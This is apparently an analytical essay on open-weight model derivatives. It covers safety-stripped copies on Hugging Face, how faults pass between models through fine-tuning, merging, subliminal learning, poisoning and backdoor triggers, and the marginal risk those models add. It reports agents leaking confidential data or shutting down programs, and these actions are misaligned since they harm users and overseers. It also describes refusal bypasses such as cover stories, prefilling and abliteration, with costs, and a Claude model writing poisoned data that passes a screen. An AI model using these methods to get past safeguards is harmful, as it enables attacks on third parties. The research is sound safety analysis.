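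Hugging Face has had similar trouble with image tools, some of which run on its own site, where it has more control than over a downloaded file. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by the watchdog AI Forensics in which seven of nine popular tools would undress a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3% of the tools AI Forensics examined had any moderation. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities. Yet Hugging Face has long treated consent as central to its rules. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* says the company aims to protect consent over how people's identities are represented.

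Hugging Face may also change owners. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the hub would stay open to models from every developer and wrote that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation. The announcement doesn't mention changes to the content rules. Nvidia sells the chips that many people use to run models, so it has a commercial reason to keep models easy to publish. It also has the computing power to test derivatives on a scale that Hugging Face might have found expensive.

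### Removing originals or copies

Removing an original model is most useful before other accounts have copied it. If Hugging Face had deleted every original in the 10a Labs data, the 8,164 compressed copies would have remained, which is 70% of the originals and compressed copies combined. Deleting an original can also destroy the best record of where a model came from, because the maker's model card and the public discussion may be deleted too. Hugging Face could avoid this by keeping a page with the model's name and the reason for removing the weights.

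Acting on the three largest copiers looks more efficient, since they made over half of the copies. But several accounts may have copied the same model. If a removal deletes a share s of all copies at random, the chance that a model with k copies loses all of them is

sᵏ

If 52% of copies are removed at random (s = 0.52), a model with two copies has a 27% chance of losing both, and a model with three has a 14% chance of losing all three. Real removals wouldn't be random, but removing half the copies would probably make far fewer than half of the models unavailable. Anyone could also compress the originals again.

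The second-largest copier's account and its 936 compressed models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says that copies persist elsewhere, but it didn't measure how many, or whether the models became harder to get. A follow-up count could show whether action against large copiers works.

Suspending some of these accounts would cause a serious problem by removing many ordinary models. Safety-stripped models make up about 80% of the largest copier's output but only 6% of the third-largest's. Suspending the third-largest account would remove thousands of ordinary models along with 364 safety-stripped ones. The hub could instead ask large copiers to stop processing models it has banned, which would not affect their other work.

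Automated removal could make many more mistakes. Almost a third of the results from 10a Labs' keyword search were irrelevant, so a hub that deleted every match would often be wrong. A filter that tested behaviour would do better, but even a small error rate matters when nearly all models are acceptable. If 12,000 of 3.2 million models broke the rules, a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag about 32,000 acceptable models. Even if it caught every violation, almost three-quarters of its flags would be wrong, so people would need to check them before the hub removed anything.

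Some people also use safety-stripped models for good reasons. 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, reports that the developer of one removal tool attributes most of the demand to legitimate research. The developer has an obvious interest in saying so, but Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert who is worried about these models, agrees that they help security professionals investigate weaknesses. Safety researchers use them too, and Han and Takahashi's audit included several. The ethics professor Catherine Flick, however, thinks the benefits are too small to justify the risk.

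Hugging Face itself needed a permissive model after an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems in July 2026. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed commercial models. Boudier (2026) writes in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that this did not work, and that the analysis involved submitting large volumes of real attack material. The incident is a good argument for keeping capable open models available to defenders, but a weaker one for safety-stripped models, because an ordinary open model might have been enough.

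Banned models can also move to other sites. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies. It gave the original uploaders a short period of notice before removal, which was fair to them but also gave users time to organise and save the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how these users uploaded them again to Hugging Face.

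Removing a model can still be useful even if copies migrate to other sites. Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering the modified model to everyone. The growth of applications around Ollama suggests that many developers use whatever is easiest to install. If so, removing a model from a convenient registry could reduce casual use even if copies survived on less familiar sites. Ollama's decisions about removing models may therefore matter as much as Hugging Face's for local applications.

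### Gated access and labels of origin

Hugging Face also lets uploaders gate a model, so users must accept conditions or share information about themselves before downloading it. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, gated models made up about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. Gating keeps a model available to researchers and can create a record of who downloaded it. But accepting conditions takes one click, and anyone who accepts them can upload an ungated copy. Hugging Face would have to gate the copies too, which it can do only if it knows where they came from.

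Stronger gates, such as checking that a user works for a security company, would stop more misuse but would exclude students and independent researchers. They make the most sense for versions of the most capable models that have had their safeguards removed. They would mostly inconvenience users of the clinic company's assistant, who need information about the model more than protection from misuse by other users.

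Labels of origin could provide that information. Hugging Face already has a field for the parent model, and Laufer and colleagues' trees show that many uploaders fill it in. The hub could require all uploaders to do so and show each model's full line of descent, along with the original licence and any warnings on earlier versions. If the clinic company discovered a fault, its warning could then appear on every declared copy. An uploader could lie or leave out an earlier model, but most copiers have no reason to hide where a model came from, and some might welcome a link that saves them writing a model card.

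Labels leave models available, so they threaten research the least and give people little reason to move elsewhere. But they do little to stop someone who wants an unsafe model, and may even help that person find one. The second-largest copier chose which models to compress by searching their descriptions for words such as "uncensored". Labels are therefore more useful when fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards by accident than when someone removes them deliberately.

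It would be even more useful with a test result. Running a broad set of automated tests on 10,000 derivatives with 8 billion parameters each would cost at most $15,000, plus the cost of grading the replies, based on the earlier estimates of under an hour of computing per model and $1.50 an hour. The hub could start with the most downloaded models and those that offer medical, legal or financial advice. It would need to test compressed copies separately, since many people run those files.

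## How misbehaviour passes from one model to another

A compressed copy of the clinic company's assistant gives the same dangerous advice as the original because it is the same model, stored less precisely. The fourth premise of the argument for new rules is instead that a fault in one model can cause a fault in another model that somebody trained or assembled separately.

### What counts as transmission

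Model A transmits a fault to model B if three things are true. A has the fault, B's developer used A's weights or outputs to make B, and B would not have the fault if the developer had used a version of A without it. The last condition is needed because fine-tuning can do damage by itself. If a company trains its model on another model's outputs and refusals weaken, any set of helpful answers might have had the same effect. A good experiment therefore trains a second model on the outputs of a faultless teacher and counts only the difference:

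transmission = fault rate of B − fault rate of B made with a faultless A

Misbehaviour can pass from one model to another when a developer fine-tunes the first model again, merges it with another model, or trains a second model on text that the first one wrote. Two models can also share a fault because they were trained on the same flawed data. This is not strictly transmission between models, but it can affect as many users, and tracing which models were built from which would not reveal it.

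### Fine-tuning a faulty model again

If one developer changes the original weights θ₀ by Δ₁, and a second developer trains the result further and changes it by Δ₂, the final model is

θ = θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂

The fault remains unless Δ₂ happens to undo it. Suppose a tutoring company fine-tunes the clinic company's model on its own lessons. These would contain hardly any refusals, so the model would probably not regain the refusals it lost in the first round, and it might lose more. This is an inference from how ordinary fine-tuning affects refusals, not a measured result.

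Broad misbehaviour seems easier to remove. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused in a model by training it on 200 harmless examples. Askin and colleagues retrained misaligned open models on small datasets of good answers, each covering one subject and task. Most of these datasets brought misalignment close to zero, even when they were unrelated to the data that had caused it. A second developer could therefore repair a model without knowing that it was faulty.

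Developers have reason to doubt that training on harmless data will remove a model's misbehaviour. A model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary chat looked almost perfectly aligned until a prompt resembled the insecure training data, so a suppressed fault may still be there. Training on harmless text written by people also made one version of GPT-4o more misaligned, but that version already had a hidden fault and had no refusal training.

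### Merging

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024) found that popular methods of merging models can pass on unsafe behaviour along with expertise. The subtitle now looks too strong as a general rule, at least for emergent misalignment.

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, worked with adapters that make a model broadly misaligned, some trained on bad medical advice and some on risky financial advice. They blended each with a second adapter:

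combined change = (1 − λ) × faulty adapter + λ × other adapter

Models that blended the medical and financial adapters equally (λ = 0.5) kept 95% of the parents' broad misalignment in Qwen and 92% in Llama. When the second adapter was harmless, about 1% remained. Misalignment fell faster than the faulty adapter's share of the blend. With the faulty medical adapter at 70%, only 37% of the broad misalignment remained in Qwen and 19% in Llama.

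The model's tendency to give bad medical answers survived merging better than its broad misalignment did. When the harmless adapter made up 40% of the blend, the Qwen model kept 37% of that tendency but only 10% of its broad misalignment. A developer who asked only general questions could wrongly conclude that merging had fixed the model. In an equal blend, both faults nearly disappeared. For these tests, the researchers scaled the harmless adapter to the size of the harmful one, which developers don't normally do. Without that scaling, one harmless adapter removed both faults at a weight of only 10%. The researchers tested only adapters, so merges of whole models may behave differently.

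Zhou and Rodolà have some indirect evidence that merging two harmless models is unlikely to produce a misaligned one. They merged two adapters, each trained on a different task and each poor at extracting a concealed word from another model's activations. No merge extracted the word more than 12.6% of the time, compared with 23.7% for a single adapter trained on both tasks. However, this is a useful skill, and misbehaviour might combine differently.

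Merging models can also weaken safeguards. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports on merges of instruct models with their own base models. Scores on a test of toxic text got worse as the base model's share grew, while scores for hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk, since it must be at least as safe as a base model that anyone can already download. This isn't guaranteed, because a merged model can behave unlike either parent. The base model is also the wrong comparison for a clinic that would otherwise have used the instruct model.

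### Learning a trait from unrelated data

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher writes insecure code, the student will learn to write it too, but the developer can try to filter that code out of the training data. Cloud and colleagues found a kind of transmission that such filters miss (*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, *Nature*, 2026).

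Researchers gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then trained a student model on what remained. The student developed the same preference, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning. Students also became misaligned when trained on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

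In the original experiments, transfer generally failed unless teacher and student shared a base model. A simplified version of the paper's theorem explains why that would matter. Suppose that both start from the same weights, and that training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Its output on any input changes by about JΔ, where J is a matrix describing how the output responds to each weight. The student has the same J because it starts at the same point. One step of training to match the teacher moves the student's weights by about η JᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two movements is

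Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, gets no closer, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the overlap could be positive or negative.

The theorem covers only one small training step and doesn't prove that the trait will show up in behaviour. It also doesn't strictly apply to most of the original teacher models, which got their traits from a system prompt that left their weights unchanged. According to Nature Asia's summary, the mechanism remains unclear and traits such as favourite animals are simplistic.

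Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the lists carry some faint meaning, such as a cat-lover's preference for the number nine. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. Noise should have weakened the transfer if meaning carried the trait, so the lists seem to carry accidental quirks of the model's weights instead. A person reading the lists is unlikely to notice these quirks.

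### Students that differ from their teachers

Work from 2026 shows that teacher and student do not have to start from the same weights, contrary to what Hadley and Gultepe conclude. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo trained small models on number lists from teachers that favoured a particular animal. They counted the students that became more likely to name that animal than any control student, and measured how much the likelihood rose in those students.

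| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
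| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

These increases exclude the student models that didn't beat every control, so the typical effect between unrelated models is even smaller. The effect evidently doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is much larger when the models have one.

Part of the signal came from how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher model's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models, but only 5–36% remained in OLMo models.

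Traits may pass between model families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. Shuffling or paraphrasing can destroy the signal in the original kind of dataset. But Draganov and colleagues found that a teacher's attitudes passed to students from other families through ordinary instructions and answers, even after the whole dataset was paraphrased. An attitude can show in prose in many ways that survive rewording, so this may be a different mechanism with a similar result.

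The method of distillation also affects how strongly misbehaviour transfers. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher only scores how probable each token is. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment still passed between a teacher and student with the same base model, and more strongly than when the student trained on the teacher's own writing. Filtering the teacher's text can't prevent this, because the student isn't trained on any. The teacher largely determined which subjects and tasks the misbehaviour reached, and the choice of text affected how strongly it transferred. An aligned teacher could also reverse the misalignment.

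The experiment closest to commercial practice concerns agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 records of an agent at work, some including harmful actions such as shutting down another program. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B leaked confidential information in 4.6% of test runs before training on these records and 24.9% afterwards. Removing every harmful action from the records before training lowered the second figure only to 24.6%.

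However, records that Gemini wrote as harmless from the start still raised the rate to 15.5%. Under the definition above, about nine percentage points of the rise were transmitted, and more than half of the rise came from something else. The leaking test used a single scenario, and the models scored 0% on separate tests of scheming. Dixit doesn't know whether the choice of tools or the order of the steps carried the trait.

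### Flawed and poisoned data

Thousands of developers can download the same public dataset, so a flaw in it could affect models that have no other connection. An attacker could also plant harmful examples in it, which is known as poisoning.

Screening the data doesn't fully solve this. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model while passing an automated screen. It succeeded after enough attempts, mostly through fiction and role-play. However, Claude could practise against the screen, which an outside attacker might not be able to do, and such screens are only one of several defences Anthropic uses.

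Datasets that are safe separately can also be dangerous when combined. Clarke and colleagues showed this with a harmless trait, answering in German. They trained Qwen3-8B on number lists from a teacher model that had been told to answer in German, with the name Michael in every request. The student never answered in German. When they added many ordinary lists without the name, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. The ordinary lists had helped to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

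They explain this with a simple regression:

trait = a × task + b × trigger

In the poisoned lists, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data determine only the sum a + b. Training happens to link the trait mostly to the task, so the trait doesn't appear in conversations about other things. The ordinary lists contain the task without the trait, which pushes a towards zero. The trait then becomes linked to the trigger instead, and the trigger produces it in any conversation.

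This explanation is possible but not established, and the effect has limits. The effect disappeared when the poisoned data lacked the trigger, and a few poisoned examples were not enough to produce it, however many clean ones the researchers added. But it makes testing a dataset by training on it alone less reliable. A small developer who combines two public datasets could get a fault that neither dataset's publisher would have found.

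### A model trained on its own answers

Self-distillation uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees an extra remark or piece of feedback, and the student learns to answer as if it had seen the same text. The developer can then repeat the process with the updated model. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) did this with 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely. The extra remark was harmless, in one case a single word of praise.

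After repeated rounds of training, Microsoft's Phi-4 14B complied with 94% of the unsafe requests in a separate test, up from 26%, and Qwen3 14B complied with 97%, up from 31%. Qwen3's compliance still reached 64% when the feedback came from a simulated user who praised refusals. These figures are close to worst cases, because the researchers reported results from the stage of training at which each model scored as least safe. The paper calls the change misalignment, but it mostly measures a loss of refusals.

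Randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause the problem, but harmless requests that the researchers selected for their effect on the weights did. The clinic company therefore appears to face little risk if it self-distills on ordinary appointment questions. It would have more reason to worry if it used the method on harmful requests to try to strengthen refusals. Self-distillation creates the fault, since the first model didn't have it, and each round then passes the damage on to the next.

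### What happens outside the laboratory

These experiments test whether faults persist when one model is used to make another. In nearly all of them, researchers planted the fault or trait themselves. The routes exist outside the laboratory, since people often fine-tune other people's derivatives and merge models on public hubs. However, none of the studies here traces a harmful fault from one public derivative into another company's product.

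Laufer and colleagues' family trees give some idea of how developers reuse weights. In many of them, most models derive directly from one popular original. A fault in that original could reach all of its descendants, while a fault in an obscure fine-tune would usually reach few other models.

Reuse of outputs is harder to see than reuse of weights. An uploader can name the model that supplied the weights without identifying the model that generated the training data, and most cards in Han and Takahashi's census don't describe that data. The trees therefore can't show how many derivatives learned from another derivative's outputs. My guess is that most developers prefer a strong, well-known teacher to somebody's small fine-tune.

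The evidence mostly suggests that faults weaken as they pass from one model to the next, unless the next developer adds something that has the same faults or reinforces them. A chain of many small derivatives is therefore less worrying than one faulty model that a great many people use as a teacher.

### A faulty coding model as a teacher

Suppose a company called Northgate fine-tunes an open model on poor code and publishes the model. A second company, Linden, uses Northgate's model to generate thousands of programming solutions and trains its own assistant on them.

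There is good evidence that Northgate's model would write insecure code, since GPT-4o did so 80% of the time after the original insecure-code training. The claim that it would also be broadly misaligned is a doubtful assumption, because few of the open models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study consistently became broadly misaligned, and training on ordinary flawed code had little effect on GPT-4o.

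Linden's decision to use these outputs is also an assumption. If it used them without checking them, its assistant would almost certainly learn to write insecure code. The assistant would learn this by imitating the outputs, which requires no hidden signal.

Linden might run a security scanner first. If 80% of the solutions are insecure and the scanner removes a share r of those, the insecure share of what remains is

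0.8(1 − r) / [0.8(1 − r) + 0.2]

A scanner that caught a quarter of the insecure solutions would lower the insecure share from 80% to 75%, and one that caught half would lower it to 67%. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, even mild broad misalignment appeared only once 75% of the code was insecure. So a mediocre scanner might keep the code's content from making Linden's assistant broadly misaligned, though the threshold comes from GPT-4o and may not hold for Linden's model. The assistant would still write a lot of insecure code.

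A hidden signal could get past the scanner, but only if Northgate's model were already broadly misaligned. If both companies had started from the same open model, Cloud and colleagues' results suggest that Linden's model could realistically inherit the misalignment. The evidence for transfer between different starting models consists mainly of animal preferences, attitudes and Dixit's agent records, so a strong effect would be a bigger assumption in that case. Linden would probably also add good examples from elsewhere, which might suppress whatever got through. Insecure code could easily pass from Northgate to Linden, but broad malice would pass only if several doubtful assumptions held at once.

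### Detecting inherited traits

Linden could test for a trait if it knew which one to look for, but a trait that nobody has thought of is harder to find. One approach is to compare a model's activations before and after training, even on unrelated text. Hadley and Gultepe report that earlier researchers exposed planted traits this way.

They also tried to find the trait in the data before any training. When they had given the teacher its trait by adding a fixed vector to its activations, the average gradient of the number lists correlated with that trait. They don't report the same success for teachers that got the trait from an instruction. The students of those teachers also didn't show the telltale internal pattern, although they had picked up the preference. Finding nothing with this kind of check would therefore mean little unless Linden knew how the teacher had acquired its fault.

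Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, propose a method that doesn't require knowing the trait. The teacher writes several datasets for different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each. Skills should change the weights by different amounts from task to task, while an inherited trait should change them in much the same way every time. The method looks for that consistent change:

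û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

Δ̄ is the average weight change, and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. If the directions don't overlap, this amounts to dividing each direction's average by its variance. For example, a hypothetical trait with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 scores 100, while a skill with an average of 5 and a variance of 9 scores about 0.6, even though the skill changed the weights far more. The developer can then exaggerate the direction û in the model and see what the model starts to talk about.

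In tests on a Qwen model, the method recovered planted animal preferences, and removing the direction it found suppressed them with almost no loss of ability. But it always returns some direction, whether or not there is a trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It can also miss a trait that varies between datasets. A backdoor that appears only with its trigger can still do serious damage, so Egan and colleagues seem too relaxed in considering this mostly harmless on the grounds that such a trait wouldn't appear reliably. The method also assumes that the trait is unrelated to the tasks, but Linden's most likely problem, a habit of writing insecure code, is closely related to them.

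Linden could check for transmission more simply by training a second copy of its assistant on solutions from the original instruct model, then sending both copies the same programming tasks, harmful requests and innocent questions. For a model of the clinic company's size, the extra training would take under an hour. The comparison would reveal only faults that Linden's prompts brought out, but it would distinguish those that came from Northgate's model from those that fine-tuning would have caused anyway.

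## How much harm modified models add

The fifth premise of the argument for new rules is that modified models add enough harm to justify the rules. Testing it requires comparing harm the way Linden could compare faults in its two assistants.

### What people would use otherwise

Marginal risk is the difference between two amounts of harm:

marginal risk = expected harm with the modified model − expected harm without it

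The harm a modified model adds depends on what people would use if it didn't exist. That alternative differs for a clinic, a criminal and a company that lets a model operate its software.

Without its fine-tuned assistant, the clinic company would probably have sold clinics the ordinary instruct model. The right comparison for its patients is therefore with users of that model, and the added harm is roughly

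urgent messages × (derivative's failure rate − instruct model's failure rate) × chance that a failure injures someone

In a hypothetical clinic, patients send 20 urgent messages a day, of which the instruct model would mishandle 2% and the fine-tuned model 4%. Fine-tuning would then add 0.4 mishandled messages a day, or 146 a year. If one in fifty of these caused an injury, that would be about three more injuries a year. Fine-tuning could also reduce harm if medical training made the assistant better at spotting emergencies. Comparing the fine-tuned assistant with no assistant is also reasonable, but that tests whether clinics should use AI at all rather than how much harm fine-tuning adds.

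The harm a modified model adds depends on how much more an attacker can do with it than with the best alternative they could get. That alternative might be the original model with a deceptive prompt, illegally resold access to a closed model, ordinary hacking software, or another safety-stripped model. Thousands of safety-stripped models already exist, so one more of the same ability adds almost no harm. The first stripped version of a much more capable model could add a lot, but only through attackers who couldn't have made it themselves.

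A broadly misbehaving model can do harm that nobody intended, especially if it has tools such as email or a database. It should be compared with the unmodified model with the same tools and permissions. By that comparison, training a Llama model on agent records in Dixit's experiment raised its rate of leaking confidential information by about 20 percentage points. Harmless records alone caused more than half of that rise, but the resulting leaks are just as harmful to the people affected.

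Even a small failure rate can also make a harmful action likely over a long task. If 0.4% of an agent's actions were harmful and the failures were independent, a task of 200 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one harmful action. If the rate were one in 10,000, the chance would be 2%. The damage depends on the agent's permissions. An assistant that drafts replies for a nurse to approve can do much less harm than one that can change prescriptions.

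### The case that the added harm is large

People who think the added harm is large usually have attackers in mind. They argue that open models are only slightly behind the best closed ones, that anyone can remove the safeguards cheaply, and that nobody can recall a model once it is released.

The evidence for the first premise is good. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the open model, released in June, matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, in hacking. AISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks.

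GLM-5.3 can do more than its predecessor, GLM-5.2. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether GLM-5.3 could build exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders in April because of this ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the detailed results. On known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero.

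Anthropic takes the second test as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold. Four successes are weak evidence for that. If four successes were split at random between two equally able models, the newer one would get all four about 6% of the time. The hands-on sessions are more persuasive. A researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. A smaller version of the model turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack for about $20 of computing.

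CAISI measured a wider gap. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on the Chrome test, against 100% for the best American model. On another exploit test, the scores were 9.4% and 44.4%. CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. Anthropic also used a different reference model, which it had announced four months before GLM-5.3's launch. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind the best American models, so the results are compatible.

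For the second premise, Fasano and colleagues tried three ways around GLM-5.3's refusals, with 50 simulated trials of each.

| Method | What the attacker does | GLM-5.3 complied | Result with Claude through Anthropic's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story | Describes the attack as a security exercise | 64% | Claude refused |
| Prefilling | Writes the start of the model's reasoning, as if it had already agreed | 92% | The service doesn't allow it |
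| Abliteration | Edits the weights to remove refusals | 100% | Customers can't reach the weights |

Editing the weights took about 2,200 hours of chip time, or $4,400. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The edited model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions.

These results support the claim that the safeguards are weak, but they also show that the modification added little. An attacker who ran the original model and prefilled its reasoning succeeded in 46 of 50 trials, four fewer than with the edited model. Most of the added risk in this test therefore came from the release of GLM-5.3. A published safety-stripped copy mainly saves an attacker some work. This is a reason to regulate upstream developers more than the people who modify their models.

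The third premise is true of any widely downloaded model, and Vonk notes that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days. Because nobody can undo a release, a developer who underestimates the danger can't correct the mistake. But a permanent release doesn't necessarily cause great harm, because a model may become less useful to attackers as software companies fix the flaws it can find and as better tools replace it.

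Together, the three premises show only that attackers can get a capable model that won't refuse. The argument also needs evidence that attackers do more damage with such a model than they would without it. Some comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency said AI had made attacks faster and cheaper, largely because attackers could combine automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (people who sell unauthorised access to closed models).

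Lower costs can increase harm even if attackers learn no new techniques, because

harm = number of attacks × success rate × damage per success

If attackers made ten times as many attempts and succeeded half as often, they would still do five times the damage. The price differences make this plausible. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an average of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 for the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, an ordinary open model is just as cheap as a safety-stripped one, and the resellers that the NCSC mentions give some attackers another option.

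### Knowledge and practice in biology

Fears about biological weapons depend on whether a model's knowledge would help someone in a laboratory. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, measured the knowledge that refusals normally hold back. Working at the research organisation FAR.AI, they removed the safeguards of Llama 3 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, in one method by fine-tuning on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then calculated

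effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous biology questions × share of dangerous requests answered

The difference in this score before and after the removal grew with model size. This is partly due to how the score is calculated. If models of every size answer nearly all requests after the removal, the score mostly reflects their knowledge, which increases with size. Even so, the result supports paying more attention to derivatives of large models than to an 8-billion-parameter assistant like the clinic company's.

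The accuracy figure comes from multiple-choice questions, which is a serious limitation. A model that picks the right answer may still be unable to help someone work through a failed experiment, and a person given good instructions may still carry them out badly.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Because the trial tested people, it is better evidence about practical harm than any set of test questions for models. If AI help made little difference, removing refusals from the same models would probably add little too, unless refusals were what limited the help.

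The trial can't rule out a moderate effect, though. By the formula used earlier to size refusal tests, a trial that split 153 people into two equal groups could reliably detect a rise in success from 10% to about 27%, but would usually miss a rise from 10% to 15%. The participants were also novices, and someone with a biology degree might make better use of a model's advice. The models date from mid-2025, so the result may not apply to the much more capable open models of late 2026.

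### The case that the added harm is small

The low cost of removing safeguards also suggests that published modified models add little to what capable attackers can already do. If an experienced team can remove a leading model's safeguards for $1,200, a state or a well-organised criminal group doesn't need a published copy. Published copies matter mainly to less skilled attackers, who are probably numerous but may struggle with the rest of an attack. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of an attack on the Firefox browser that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3. It could take files from a visitor's computer, but a criminal would still need to set up a website and get victims to visit it. GLM-5.3 is also too large for a laptop, so the attacker would have to rent data-centre chips or pay a service to run it.

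Attackers have other tools. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers could already find many of the same flaws as Mythos without such models. This argument is stronger for finding flaws than for building complete exploits, which GLM-5.3 can do with little supervision. But the NCSC's account gives it some support. Martin says that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new, and that established security practices could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

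Refusals also get in the way of legitimate work. A security team may need to attack its own network to find weak points, and its request can look identical to a criminal's. A nurse may need to know how much of a drug is fatal. Hugging Face's staff had this problem when closed models failed to help them analyse the July break-in. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders, and report that trusted organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Smaller organisations without that access may have to rely on open models. That is a good reason to give them capable tools, but it doesn't show that everyone needs a model that refuses nothing.

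Openness has wider benefits, though they are hard to measure. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Cheap open models put pressure on the prices of closed ones, let companies switch suppliers, and give users local control. Vonk, who has often argued for local control, still runs small models for dictation and images on local hardware, but now thinks openness also helps attackers once a model is capable enough.

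Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy. They cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, and infer that open models may bring similar gains. The inference is reasonable but loose, because many open-weight developers keep their training data and code private. Most of these benefits come from ordinary open models and well-meant derivatives, so they are a much stronger argument against broad restrictions on fine-tuning than against restrictions on models with their safeguards removed.

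In early autumn, Lambert supported the case for small added harm by arguing that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, attacks would have increased without a sudden change in the kind of risk. By then GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and Lambert saw little evidence of major disruption. A wave of critical vulnerabilities followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert mostly stands by the argument, but is now nervous about it and concedes that it may have been wrong to call a costly period of repairs "fine". The surge in discovered flaws doesn't settle whether Lambert was right, because defenders also use AI to find flaws.

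### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

A developer can estimate marginal risk before a release by modifying its own model as an attacker would. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describes how OpenAI did this in 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and measured the result. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing open or closed models, and released it. Other people have since published hundreds of versions without safeguards, as OpenAI had assumed they would when it designed the test.

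Such worst-case testing is much more informative than counting the refusals of an unmodified model, but the choice of comparison can make the result too reassuring. A closed model of equal ability is less useful to an attacker, because its provider can detect misuse and cut off access. The standard also changes with each release. If every new model is 5% more dangerous than the last, each can pass, but after twenty releases the danger is about 2.7 times its original level. Özcan and colleagues object to this changing standard and to the lack of outside oversight of OpenAI's decision.

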